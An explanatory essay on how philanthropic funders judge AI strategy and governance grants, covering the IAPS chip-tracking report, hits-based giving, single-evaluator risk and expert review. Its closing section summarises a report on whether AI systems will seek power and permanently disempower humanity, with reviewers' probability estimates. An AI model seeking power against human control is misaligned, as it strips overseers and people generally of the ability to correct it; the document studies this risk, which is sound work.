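# How Philanthropic Funders Judge AI Strategy Research Without Outcome Metrics

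## What AI strategy grants pay for and why results cannot score them

AI strategy research is the study of what governments, companies and other institutions should do about advanced AI, which of them should do it, and in what order. It includes research on AI governance, which *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2020) defines as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. Some of the work is technical, such as a design for tracking computer chips, and some is closer to history or law. Most of it results in a document that people in governments or AI companies may not read.

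Philanthropic funders pay for much AI strategy research. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which advises its partner foundation, Good Ventures, and other donors on grants. These funders lack an outcome metric, meaning a measure of what a grant changed in the world rather than what the grantee produced. They hope the research will lower the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, so they cannot count results the way a funder of malaria nets can count infections.

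### What the money buys

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is one of the older grantees. In May 2020 it received $450,000, which it intended to spend on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2020). In December 2021 it received a much larger grant of $2,537,600 over two years, which Open Philanthropy said was for conducting AI governance research and developing a talent pipeline for people who want to enter the field. The stated purpose named no report, number of trainees or policy. GovAI could meet that purpose by doing research and training people, and Open Philanthropy later described it as an organisation that does research and helps to build a research community. Open Philanthropy's list also shows two grants totalling $1 million in November 2024 and two more totalling about $3.4 million in February 2025.

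The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that works on AI policy and standards, international governance, and the governance of computing power. Its first grant, in January 2024, was $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs, including the development of its researchers. Open Philanthropy stated no other purpose for the grant, and gave IAPS another $828,049 on the same terms three months later. In April 2025, IAPS received a two-year grant of $11,510,081, which Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) lists as general support. The grants therefore paid for the organisation's time, some of which went into a report on chips, discussed in the next pages.

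Forethought researches how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. In February 2026 it received $365,000 from five regrantors, people who are given a budget by a funder or platform and can each recommend grants from it on their own. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* prints their reasons. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had asked Forethought to apply and gave $200,000; he saw its value largely in high-level thinking about what people should do. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and said Forethought's work had raised several areas of research that he and some of his collaborators had not considered. None of the other grant records includes a reader's report that strategy research changed his own plans. But Perez is also the donor, and a change in his research plans does not show that the work made the world safer.

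Reports, briefings and citations are a grantee's outputs. When a policymaker or company takes up an idea, that is an intermediate result. The outcome is the change in the risk itself. A funder can see the outputs in full but cannot observe the outcome. It sees intermediate results in part, because a bill is public but a senator's reasons for backing it mostly are not.

### From a chip report to a defence bill

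*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, introduces ways to determine where an AI chip physically is. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, but regulators cannot reliably track where those chips end up. The paper compares several methods and describes the obstacles, including the strong motive that the holder of a smuggled chip has to fake its location. IAPS suggested that regulators could use location data to direct their investigators and to find stolen or missing chips. At this stage, a funder can judge the paper on its merits by asking an engineer whether the methods would work.

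In April 2025, Open Philanthropy renewed its support for IAPS with an $11.5 million grant, almost four times the size of its first. The following month, lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to verify the location of advanced AI chips, so the bill's progress could not have persuaded the funder to increase its support.

In the debate that followed, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cited IAPS estimates that a rollout could take as little as six months and would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A funder can observe this kind of intermediate result. It shows that people used IAPS's figures when arguing about the bill, but it is much weaker evidence that the bill exists because of IAPS.

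Too many other causes favored the Chip Security Act to tell how much IAPS contributed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, had estimated that smugglers took 100,000 controlled chips into China in a single year, within a range of tens of thousands to a million, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports. CNAS has also received money from Open Philanthropy, though the record at issue shows only a $24,350 planning grant, so the funder could count the same success under two grantees. GeoComply, which sells location technology, argued for the bill in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, the congressional committee on China cited its own report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips, new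 smuggling prosecutions, and the bill's fit with President Trump's AI Action Plan. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026), which reports those reasons, does not mention IAPS.

Results also depend on luck, and no grant investigator in 2024 could have forecast what happened to the bill in late 2026. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put it into the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Maggie Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026), writes that Washington had soured on Nvidia after its chief executive briefly resigned the month before.

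To credit the grant with a result, a funder would need to know its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. That depends on whether IAPS would have found another donor, and whether CNAS or GeoComply would have advanced the idea by themselves, perhaps six months later. Nobody can rerun 2024 without the grant to check, and because it paid for general running costs, it is not even clear which piece of work would not have been done.

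The law may also differ from what Brass and Aarne proposed. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman read the version that the House committee passed and found that it lets the Commerce Department choose from about four mechanisms, including signal-based location checks and periodic on-site audits. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the press account of the draft agrees on the main point. The bill could pass, a funder could record a success, and Commerce could then choose a mechanism that Brass and Aarne did not propose. The same version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism. If Congress passes the package this winter and that deadline holds, the rule could arrive almost four years after the first IAPS grant, and any effect on smuggling would come later still.

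People also disagree about whether the effect would be good. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could comply. Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other critics fear government surveillance, or a repeat of the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a back door for the police. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and that the mechanism decrypts nothing. Engineers can settle some of these disputes, but it is harder to tell whether tighter control of chips makes an AI catastrophe less likely, and passing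 the bill would give no evidence either way.

### Betting on a few large successes

Open Philanthropy had an answer to this problem before it made most of its AI grants. In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky argued that a funder should accept projects with a better than 90% chance of failure if the expected value is high enough. A $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths prevents the same expected number as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of preventing none, so a funder that cares about expected value should be indifferent between them. Karnofsky then gave reasons to think that the best opportunities resemble the second grant. Venture capitalists already back long shots, and some past philanthropic ones did enormous good, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research before the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's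 funding of the contraceptive pill. Philanthropists also need neither a profit nor wide public approval, so they can fund projects that governments and investors will not.

If that is right, several ordinary safeguards become obstacles. Karnofsky would not require strong evidence in advance, agreement among experts, or a written case that convinces outsiders. He instead asks funders to know the field deeply, leave the decision to a few people, and consider the best and worst plausible results.

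The historical examples are weak evidence because they were selected for success and nobody has compared them with the failures. The comparison with venture capital is more seriously flawed, because an investor eventually learns what a company sold for, whereas a strategy funder who expects nine failures in ten can read almost any record as consistent with the plan. Suppose one investigator picks a hit one time in ten and another one time in twenty. Over twenty grants, the better investigator has a 12% chance of no hits and the worse one has a 36% chance. A funder who saw no hits could hardly tell which investigator had picked the grants, even if everyone could recognise a hit immediately. Peter Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed that someone count the hits and offered $1,500 for the work.

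Muehlhauser applied the same philosophy to AI governance in 2020, starting with a success from another field. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report by Ash Carter and others on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for the authors to meet Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the two senators introduced the law that paid for dismantling much of that arsenal, 7,616 warheads by 2013. Nunn said afterwards that the report had an "astounding effect" on him. This is about as good as evidence of policy influence gets, because the law was introduced within months and Nunn himself described the report's effect. But the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, according to a later book by Carter and William Perry quoted in a footnote, so even in this case it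 is unclear how much the report added.

Muehlhauser could not say which intermediate goals were worth reaching in AI, a difficulty he saw as mostly absent from the nuclear case. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. He calls this sign uncertainty, and it reduces a grant's expected value more than ordinary doubt about success does. In his example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If 15 of those 40 percentage points are instead a chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 25 minus 15, or 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000.

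Open Philanthropy paid for research into which intermediate goals would be good to pursue, and the GovAI grants were partly for this. It also funded work on a few goals it had come to favour, such as better methods of gaining high assurance in AI systems, along with training, recruitment and advice to governments. In 2020 it had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its views were changing too fast, so nobody could score the grants against such a list.

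### What Coefficient Giving asks of applicants

The more recent statement is Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026. It invited work in six areas, including law and "strategic analysis and threat modeling", which covers questions such as how fast AI will advance and how it could do harm. Applicants had to offer a theory of change, meaning a plausible account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Coefficient Giving also assessed their track record and strategic judgement, which it defined as how well they decide under uncertainty and how openly they reason. Those three criteria carried the most weight in the first round. Coefficient Giving considered the project's risks, scale and cost-effectiveness later.

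The last of these covers whether the budget is reasonable for the planned activities and what burdens the project imposes on other people. It sounds like a measure of results, but the funder does not ask for an estimate of risk reduced per dollar. For research projects, the funder prefers a question that bears on catastrophic risk, a realistic scope, an experienced leader and an established institution. It also suggests a useful test, which is whether any of the likely findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A reviewer can apply that test before the work starts to screen out research that could not matter, but it does not show whether the remaining research will matter.

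Coefficient Giving finds grants through an open call or its own search, and has now moved more of its staff to the search. In the open call, an applicant spent about an hour on an expression of interest and, if invited, two to six hours on a full proposal. If that went well, a grant investigator questioned the applicant, helped reshape the plan, settled a budget and wrote the case for the grant. The review may include outside advisers, and someone senior must then approve the grant (in 2016 every grant needed the signatures of Karnofsky and Cari Tuna). First grants typically run for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and the funder considers further funding once it has "more evidence of project success". For strategy research, that evidence has to consist of outputs and perhaps an intermediate result.

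### Whether a grantmaker can learn to judge

All of these criteria depend on someone's judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting professional intuition. Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition and Klein the skill of people such as fire commanders; they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. The first condition is a regular environment, with stable links between cues a person could pick up and what happens next. The second is an opportunity to learn those links through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders have both, since burning buildings give warning before they collapse and the commanders soon see the outcome. Stock pickers lack the first, because the price already reflects whatever the public information could reveal.

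Strategy grantmaking does badly on both conditions. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts are made in what is, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity" environment, partly because Philip Tetlock had found that experienced experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. A grant for AI strategy research depends on this type of forecast, because the funder must predict that a report will change what an institution does and that the change will lower a risk years later. Kahneman and Klein do count poker as an environment where skill develops despite the large role of chance, but poker players find out within minutes whether they have won a hand, so the game is a poor analogy for a funder who might cite it to defend hits-based giving.

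Investigators get better feedback on some parts of the job. They learn within a year or two whether a team finished its report, and they can find out whether specialists thought it sound. With enough grants, they could plausibly become skilled at predicting both. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. The risk is that investigators will carry the confidence they earn on these predictions into judgements about impact, where they get no feedback to correct it. Confidence is a poor guide anyway, because it often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, and a polished theory of change is very consistent. Judging people instead is also unreliable. The review of professions that Kahneman and Klein draw on lists personnel selectors and college admissions officers among the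 experienced professionals who perform poorly.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a funder that gives a think tank $11.5 million makes it larger and better known, and may then take its prominence as proof that the grant was a good choice.

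When cues are weak, simple statistical rules often beat human judges, mainly because the rules are consistent. But Kahneman and Klein note that building such a rule requires a measurable criterion and a body of similar cases. A strategy funder has no such criterion. For organisations, they both recommend the more modest premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Coefficient Giving similarly asks applicants to identify how their project could fail, although people applying for money have little reason to answer candidly.

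## Decisions by one investigator

At Coefficient Giving, one grant investigator provides most of the judgement behind a grant, and also decides which candidates to pursue and whom else to consult. Open Philanthropy once distinguished two ways to run a foundation. Leaders can judge each project their staff find, or they can find staff they trust and defer heavily to them. Open Philanthropy aimed for something close to the second, and Manifund defers even more in its regranting program.

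### From first contact to approval

In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner described the process she then managed at Open Philanthropy. An investigator often hears of a possible grant from other people in the field, and sometimes looks for someone to carry out a project the funder already wants. The investigator first finds out what the money would pay for, what a larger or smaller grant would achieve, who else might give and what could go wrong. If the idea still looks good, the investigator asks senior staff for permission to express "strong interest". Toner wanted this step to come early so that applicants would not spend weeks arguing for a grant the funder was never going to make.

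Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* includes this stage, although some of its teams regularly skip it. The investigation that follows typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for a complex grant. The investigator then sends a fuller write-up to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within one or two weeks and typically ask nothing more of the applicant. An outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, does the legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved have gone through.

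The $55 million grant that founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019 shows the kind of evidence an investigator collects. CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government on security and new technology, with an initial focus on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* names Muehlhauser as the investigator. The case for the grant depended heavily on CSET's first leader, Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy talked to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking and came to believe that they respected him. It called these conversations "effectively reference checks" and held them on background, so outsiders do not know whom it asked or whether anyone had doubts. Coefficient Giving's current description of the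 process does not mention references, which may mean that each investigator decides whether to take them.

Much of the write-up answers questions from *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), which Levine adapted from the funder's internal guidance. He asks which person the grant is a bet on, who else could pay and why they have not, and why the applicant cannot use money it already has. A well-funded organisation may propose a project that appeals to the funder but would happen anyway, in which case the grant really pays for something else. When an organisation offers training or support to others in its field, Levine suggests asking the recipients whether they would rather have the money themselves. This test suits GovAI's training better than its research, since the officials who might read a GovAI report are not competing for the same grants.

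Levine also has investigators imagine a thoughtful friend who expects the grant to achieve nothing. They write down the friend's argument and explain why it does not change their mind. In the CSET case, Open Philanthropy published several such reservations. It might be too early to give policymakers useful advice about advanced AI. CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on premature, harmful regulation. If Matheny left, the funder would have to reconsider its support. These are serious objections, and the one about regulation concerns whether the grant would do good or harm. Levine hoped the exercise would stop investigators from following faulty reasoning too far. But the person who wants to make the grant writes both the argument against it and the reply, so the exercise probably works better on errors that investigators will notice when prompted than on errors they can't see.

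### How far approvers defer

In March 2017 Toner added an account of the "50/40/10 rule", which set how far senior staff had to agree with the grantmaking of a program officer, the specialist who usually acts as investigator in a field. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least 50% of the officer's grantmaking. They had to be able to easily imagine supporting at least 90% of it if they knew more. The remaining 10% could fail both tests. Open Philanthropy called these grants discretionary and approved them through a much shorter process, with basic checks for risks to itself.

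If a program officer recommends $20 million of grants in a year, senior staff must be convinced about at least $10 million. They can be unconvinced about another $8 million if they can see how they might come to support those grants, and the officer can spend the remaining $2 million on grants that senior staff cannot imagine supporting. So for up to half of the portfolio, only the program officer has to believe that the grants are a good idea. Toner did not specify whether the percentages referred to dollars or to the number of grants, which makes a large difference when one grant is worth $55 million.

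Toner defended the rule by arguing that each additional decision-maker has to understand the case, and that a funder that must explain everything to many people will end up making simpler grants. She hoped that senior staff would eventually check only a claim or two and occasionally ask a question. Sometimes another colleague examined the case intensively, but the grant did not need that colleague's approval.

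Coefficient Giving still gives certain senior program staff a small pool for discretionary grants outside the standard approval process. Its current account does not mention the 50/40/10 rule or give any other percentages, so it is unclear how often approvers must be convinced and how often they may defer. The pressure to defer will increase if giving grows faster than the number of senior staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, and the organisation wants to grow again while still being able to make big decisions quickly.

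### Regranting

A Manifund regrantor chooses a project and an amount without having to convince a senior colleague, and usually posts a reason beside the grant. The grants on Manifund's public list range from $50 to Nanda's $200,000 for Forethought. Some reasons run to several paragraphs, but Richard Ngo explained his $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which trains people in AI safety, in one sentence. Two of the five gifts to Forethought are listed without a reason.

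Some regrantors still ask other people for advice. Thomas Larsen consulted several people he trusts before backing a research team, to which he gave $40,000 in total. Joel Becker wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. But regrantors choose their own advisers, and outsiders cannot tell whether a more sceptical one was available.

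Manifund also has to approve the project. Its list of grants does not describe what the approver checks or include a separate assessment of whether a project is worth the money, so an outsider has no grounds for treating the approval as a second opinion on the merits. In one case, Austin Chen was both approver and regrantor. He wrote that he was excited to approve AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, and gave it $10,000 in the same comment.

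### Five ways one evaluator can fail

Single-evaluator risk is the chance that one person's error, bias or conflict of interest decides a grant because nobody else examines it in depth. These problems need different remedies.

The simplest risk is random error. An investigator may misjudge a proposal because of a good meeting, a tiring week or a reference who happened to be generous. Suppose a project falls short of the funder's bar by one standard deviation of the investigator's error, roughly the size of a typical mistake. If the errors follow a bell curve, the investigator will fund the project about 16% of the time. If two people judged it separately and the funder averaged their estimates, the chance would fall to about 8%. An approver who reads the investigator's write-up offers much less protection, because both rely on the same evidence. There is no clear documented case of such an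 error among AI strategy grants. To find one, a funder would have to give the same proposal to two investigators working independently, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published such a comparison.

A stable bias does more damage because it recurs. If an investigator always overrates one kind of project by one standard deviation, the chance of funding the project in the example rises from 16% to 50%. The public record shows stable preferences. Toner described a particularly compelling type of grantee as someone "especially competent and/or aligned with our values", and wrote that if the person was strong enough, the funder should not worry much about whether the idea looked strong. Open Philanthropy noted that Matheny seemed to share its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It may be right to prefer such people, since they need less supervision. The preference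 becomes a bias if shared views lead an investigator to overrate someone's competence, or to pass over people who think the funder's strategy is wrong. Without outcomes, it is hard to tell whether the preference is justified or has become a bias.

Conflicts of interest are better documented, especially for the $30 million that OpenAI received over three years from 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived with Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was also to join OpenAI's board as part of the grant. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the organisations most worth getting close to, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", but did not say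 whether those advisers included Amodei and Christiano. It also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, and nothing in the disclosure shows that the relationships changed the decision.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is an awkward case because a close relationship was also the purpose of the grant. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research its money would fund, and it counted existing informal relationships with OpenAI staff as an advantage. An investigator who knows a small field well will often have friends in it, and those friendships can both inform and bias the investigator's judgment.

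Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now requires investigators to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that may overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer, take the investigator off the grant, or have the investigator tell the approvers about the conflict. The choice depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, and in a field as small as AI strategy there may not be one. The policy also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, though it allows this under certain conditions.

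Manifund relies more on disclosure. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and an event venue, and mentioned that her employer had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Larsen included a conflict-of-interest note with his $10,000 grant to Lightcone. Readers who know about a connection can discount the recommendation, but the connected person has still made the grant.

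Grantees may also come to depend on one person's favour. Lyptus raised $150,000 through Manifund in April 2026, all of it from Becker. If he had been unconvinced, Lyptus would have had to find another regrantor or another source of funding. A group in that position has reason to choose work that its one supporter likes, and to keep quiet if it thinks the supporter is wrong. Nothing on the Manifund list suggests that Lyptus has done either. Levine reports a milder version of the problem at Open Philanthropy, where many applicants seemed to be constantly guessing what they could get funded. Some asked for too little because they had never considered that they could get more.

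CSET depended on one funder on a much larger scale. Open Philanthropy gave it another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its three grants to $101.9 million. An article on CSET's website put the centre's total funding at over $100 million after the third grant, so nearly all of it may have come from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser's name is on the first grant, but a funder can replace an investigator and keep supporting the grantee, so CSET is a weaker example than Lyptus of dependence on one person.

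The last problem arises when the investigator leaves. A successor can read the write-up but did not take part in the conversations behind it, and a reference who spoke frankly to someone they trusted may not do so again. The OpenAI grant was especially exposed to this because Karnofsky planned to visit the company about once a week and serve on its board. He later left the funder (Open Philanthropy, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). There is no public record of what knowledge, if any, the funder lost with him, so the example shows only the risk of a grant depending on one person.

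### What ARPA-E's program directors did

The best evidence on individual discretion comes from the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology. Its program directors are technical experts who serve for about three years. Outside reviewers score every full proposal, but the director may overrule them, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts the director's choice. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) could therefore compare the proposals ARPA-E funded with those it would have funded by score alone.

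They collected the reviews of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviewers each. In a program that funded nine proposals, for example, they called a funded proposal "promoted" if it was not among the nine with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million in total, 55% were promoted. The figure would have been closer to 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so the directors used the scores but did not follow them closely.

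When two proposals in the same program had the same average score, directors tended to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. They seemed to look for at least one high score, and a low score from another reviewer did not put them off. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative". When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the result for disagreement in general weakened, but the preference for proposals with at least one high score became stronger.

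With one exception, promoted projects did about as well as the rest at producing publications, patent applications and commercial progress such as private investment. Projects that a ranking by lowest score would have excluded were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

This does not show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have. Goldstein and Kearney had no results for the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, which is the most important comparison. Their sample was also small. They estimate that promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely, so there could be a substantial loss even though the difference was not significant. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and Kearney disclosed that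 he works as an investor for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

The result is harder still to apply to AI strategy research. A think tank can nearly always publish a report, so publication is weak evidence that the grant was a good one, and there are no patents to count. ARPA-E's directors also had several outside opinions when they chose, whereas a regrantor may have none. In this field too, a person with real discretion will probably choose a different portfolio from a panel's average, with more projects that some people love and others dislike. The study also offers a method for strategy funders, who could collect outside scores before each decision, let the investigator overrule them and record where the two differed.

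### The case for one decision-maker

One good reason to accept some of these risks is speed. IFP, a US think tank, argues that science agencies could make grants faster and fund riskier work if they let talented program officers decide. The advantage is clearest for small, urgent grants. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor, gave $500 of emergency travel money for someone to attend a conference in New York. A committee that met every few months could easily have approved it too late. Speed matters less for a five-year grant to a new think tank, because the sum is large enough to justify another month of investigation.

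Another reason is clear responsibility. If a regrantor's choices turn out badly, everyone can see who made them, while the members of a committee can each say that they had doubts. It also helps applicants to know whom they have to convince. Toner contrasted Open Philanthropy with foundations whose boards meet periodically, where staff may struggle to predict which grants will pass. But naming the investigator only creates accountability if other people can eventually tell whether the decision was good. For strategy research, that mostly means judging whether the investigator's reasoning was sound at the time, so the reasoning has to be available.

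The strongest reason to let one person decide is that they can back an idea a committee would reject. Gavin Leech supplied $97,000 of the $100,000 that Manifund regrantors gave to a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI. A panel needing broad agreement might well have refused. But one enthusiast can also fund a project that everyone else has rightly judged harmful. Even with a harmless project, a lone funder has to ask why nobody else has paid for it. Nanda considered this when he gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*, and concluded that other funders had overlooked the project rather than turned it down.

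People who have the authority to take risks may not use it. The US National Science Foundation once allowed its staff to make small exploratory grants with less bureaucracy and fewer internal vetoes. They could commit up to 5% of the budget but used about 0.6%, according to the Good Science Project. Even so, an evaluation based on citations, interviews and a survey found the grants highly successful. ARPA-E's directors used their freedom much more, perhaps because they could not stay long enough to benefit from a record of safe choices. Anyone who defends Coefficient Giving's model on these grounds should ask how many discretionary grants its staff make and whether senior colleagues would have rejected them.

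### What an outsider can check

The public description of a grant may be a single sentence. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum "to support its work on AI policy", and added only that this fell within its work on AI risk. An outsider can look up what the Safe AI Forum has published since and whether it received more money, but can't find out who investigated the grants or why that person thought they were worth more than a million dollars.

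Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* explains that the funder published an in-depth account of most grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default. Program officers had also written one document for both colleagues and the public. Open Philanthropy later had other staff write the public version, which saved the program officers time but meant that outsiders no longer read the document on which the decision was based. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* describes a procedure in which the communications team drafted the text, the investigator approved it and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. Other staff wrote even the long CSET page, and CSET reviewed it before publication.

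Some of the reasons for publishing less are good. Coefficient Giving's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* points out that opponents of a policy could use a detailed write-up to anticipate what a grantee will do. The funder also says it gets most of its critical feedback from people who know the field, which is reasonable, although many of those people also hope for its money. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it promises to list the vast majority of grants in its database, usually within a few months. It withholds a few grants when publishing them could endanger the grantee or make its work much less effective.

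Outsiders can now see few of Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest. Since August 2017 it has generally left relationships out of its public write-ups, and it has removed most of the older disclosures to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that it kept a few disclosures where the relationship was already public or was important to the case for the grant. The people who approve a grant still consider these relationships, but a reader cannot tell whether an investigator with a close friend at the grantee stepped aside, brought in another reviewer or only told a manager.

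Manifund publishes more about much smaller sums. It lists a name for every regrant and often a reason, even for gifts of $10,000, and it has preserved the conflict notes on Lightcone. But regrantors write their reasons where the applicant will read them, which discourages criticism, and most of the published comments are positive. Coefficient Giving's internal write-ups are probably more candid. Levine wanted investigators to include in them the best argument against a grant and predictions that could be checked later. Open Philanthropy once published those predictions but by 2019 was keeping them private.

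## Expert review and how far reviewers agree

A funder can check a single investigator's judgment by asking an outside expert. Government science agencies do this with most proposals, and Coefficient Giving's investigators can consult outside advisers. An outside opinion is more useful when it depends more on the proposal than on who reviewed it. For more than forty years, researchers have tested how much reviewers of science funding proposals agree, mostly with discouraging results. AI strategy has no comparable public experiment, but in one set of published reviews, a dozen people answered the same questions about the same piece of work.

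### What a reviewer is asked, and who can answer

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied four Norwegian research funders, three of which ask reviewers to judge a proposal's excellence, impact and implementation. All three criteria can be applied to AI strategy. Excellence would cover whether the proposed method could answer the question, and implementation whether the team could do the work with its budget. A specialist can judge both much as a chemist would judge a chemistry proposal. Impact is harder to judge because it requires long-range forecasting, at which experts have a poor record.

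The right reviewer also depends on which part of the proposal is in doubt. For a plan to track AI chips, a hardware engineer could say whether a smuggler can fake a chip's location, and a lawyer could say whether the Commerce Department has the authority to require tracking. Few people know both subjects well, and many of them work at the handful of think tanks that apply to the same funders. A chip analyst at CNAS would be well qualified to review an IAPS proposal, but she might be too harsh if she is competing with IAPS for her next grant, or too generous because more work on chips would make her own subject more prominent.

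Danielle Li (2017) examined this trade-off in medical research funding at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work close to their own. A funder that excludes everyone with a connection to the applicant therefore loses information along with the bias. It could instead ask the close expert for facts, such as whether somebody has already done the work, and ask a reader with less at stake to score the application.

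### Twelve reviews of one report

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report called *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* Open Philanthropy asked people outside the organisation to review it and has published twelve of the reviews. Two of the reviewers are anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but did not want it published in the same form. The reviewers were judging a finished draft, so they had more information than someone who reads a proposal. But the value of many AI strategy grants depends largely on the report's subject, which is how likely advanced AI is to escape human control.

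*Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is one completed copy of Open Philanthropy's review form. Reviewers summarised the argument, said whether they found it clear, reasonable and convincing, and then gave a rough probability for each step. According to the instructions, even a rough number was more useful than a word like "plausible". Carlsmith would see the answers by default, but reviewers could send private remarks by email.

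Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true:

1. **Timelines:** by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. **Incentives:** there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
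4. **High-impact failures:** some systems will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. **Disempowerment:** this will leave almost all of humanity permanently without power.
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

The table lists the reviewers' answers alongside Carlsmith's own. Nate Soares estimated the first step at 85% and grouped the other five into two stages at 95% each. A dash means the reviewer gave no separate figure.

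| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
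| *Carlsmith (author)* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
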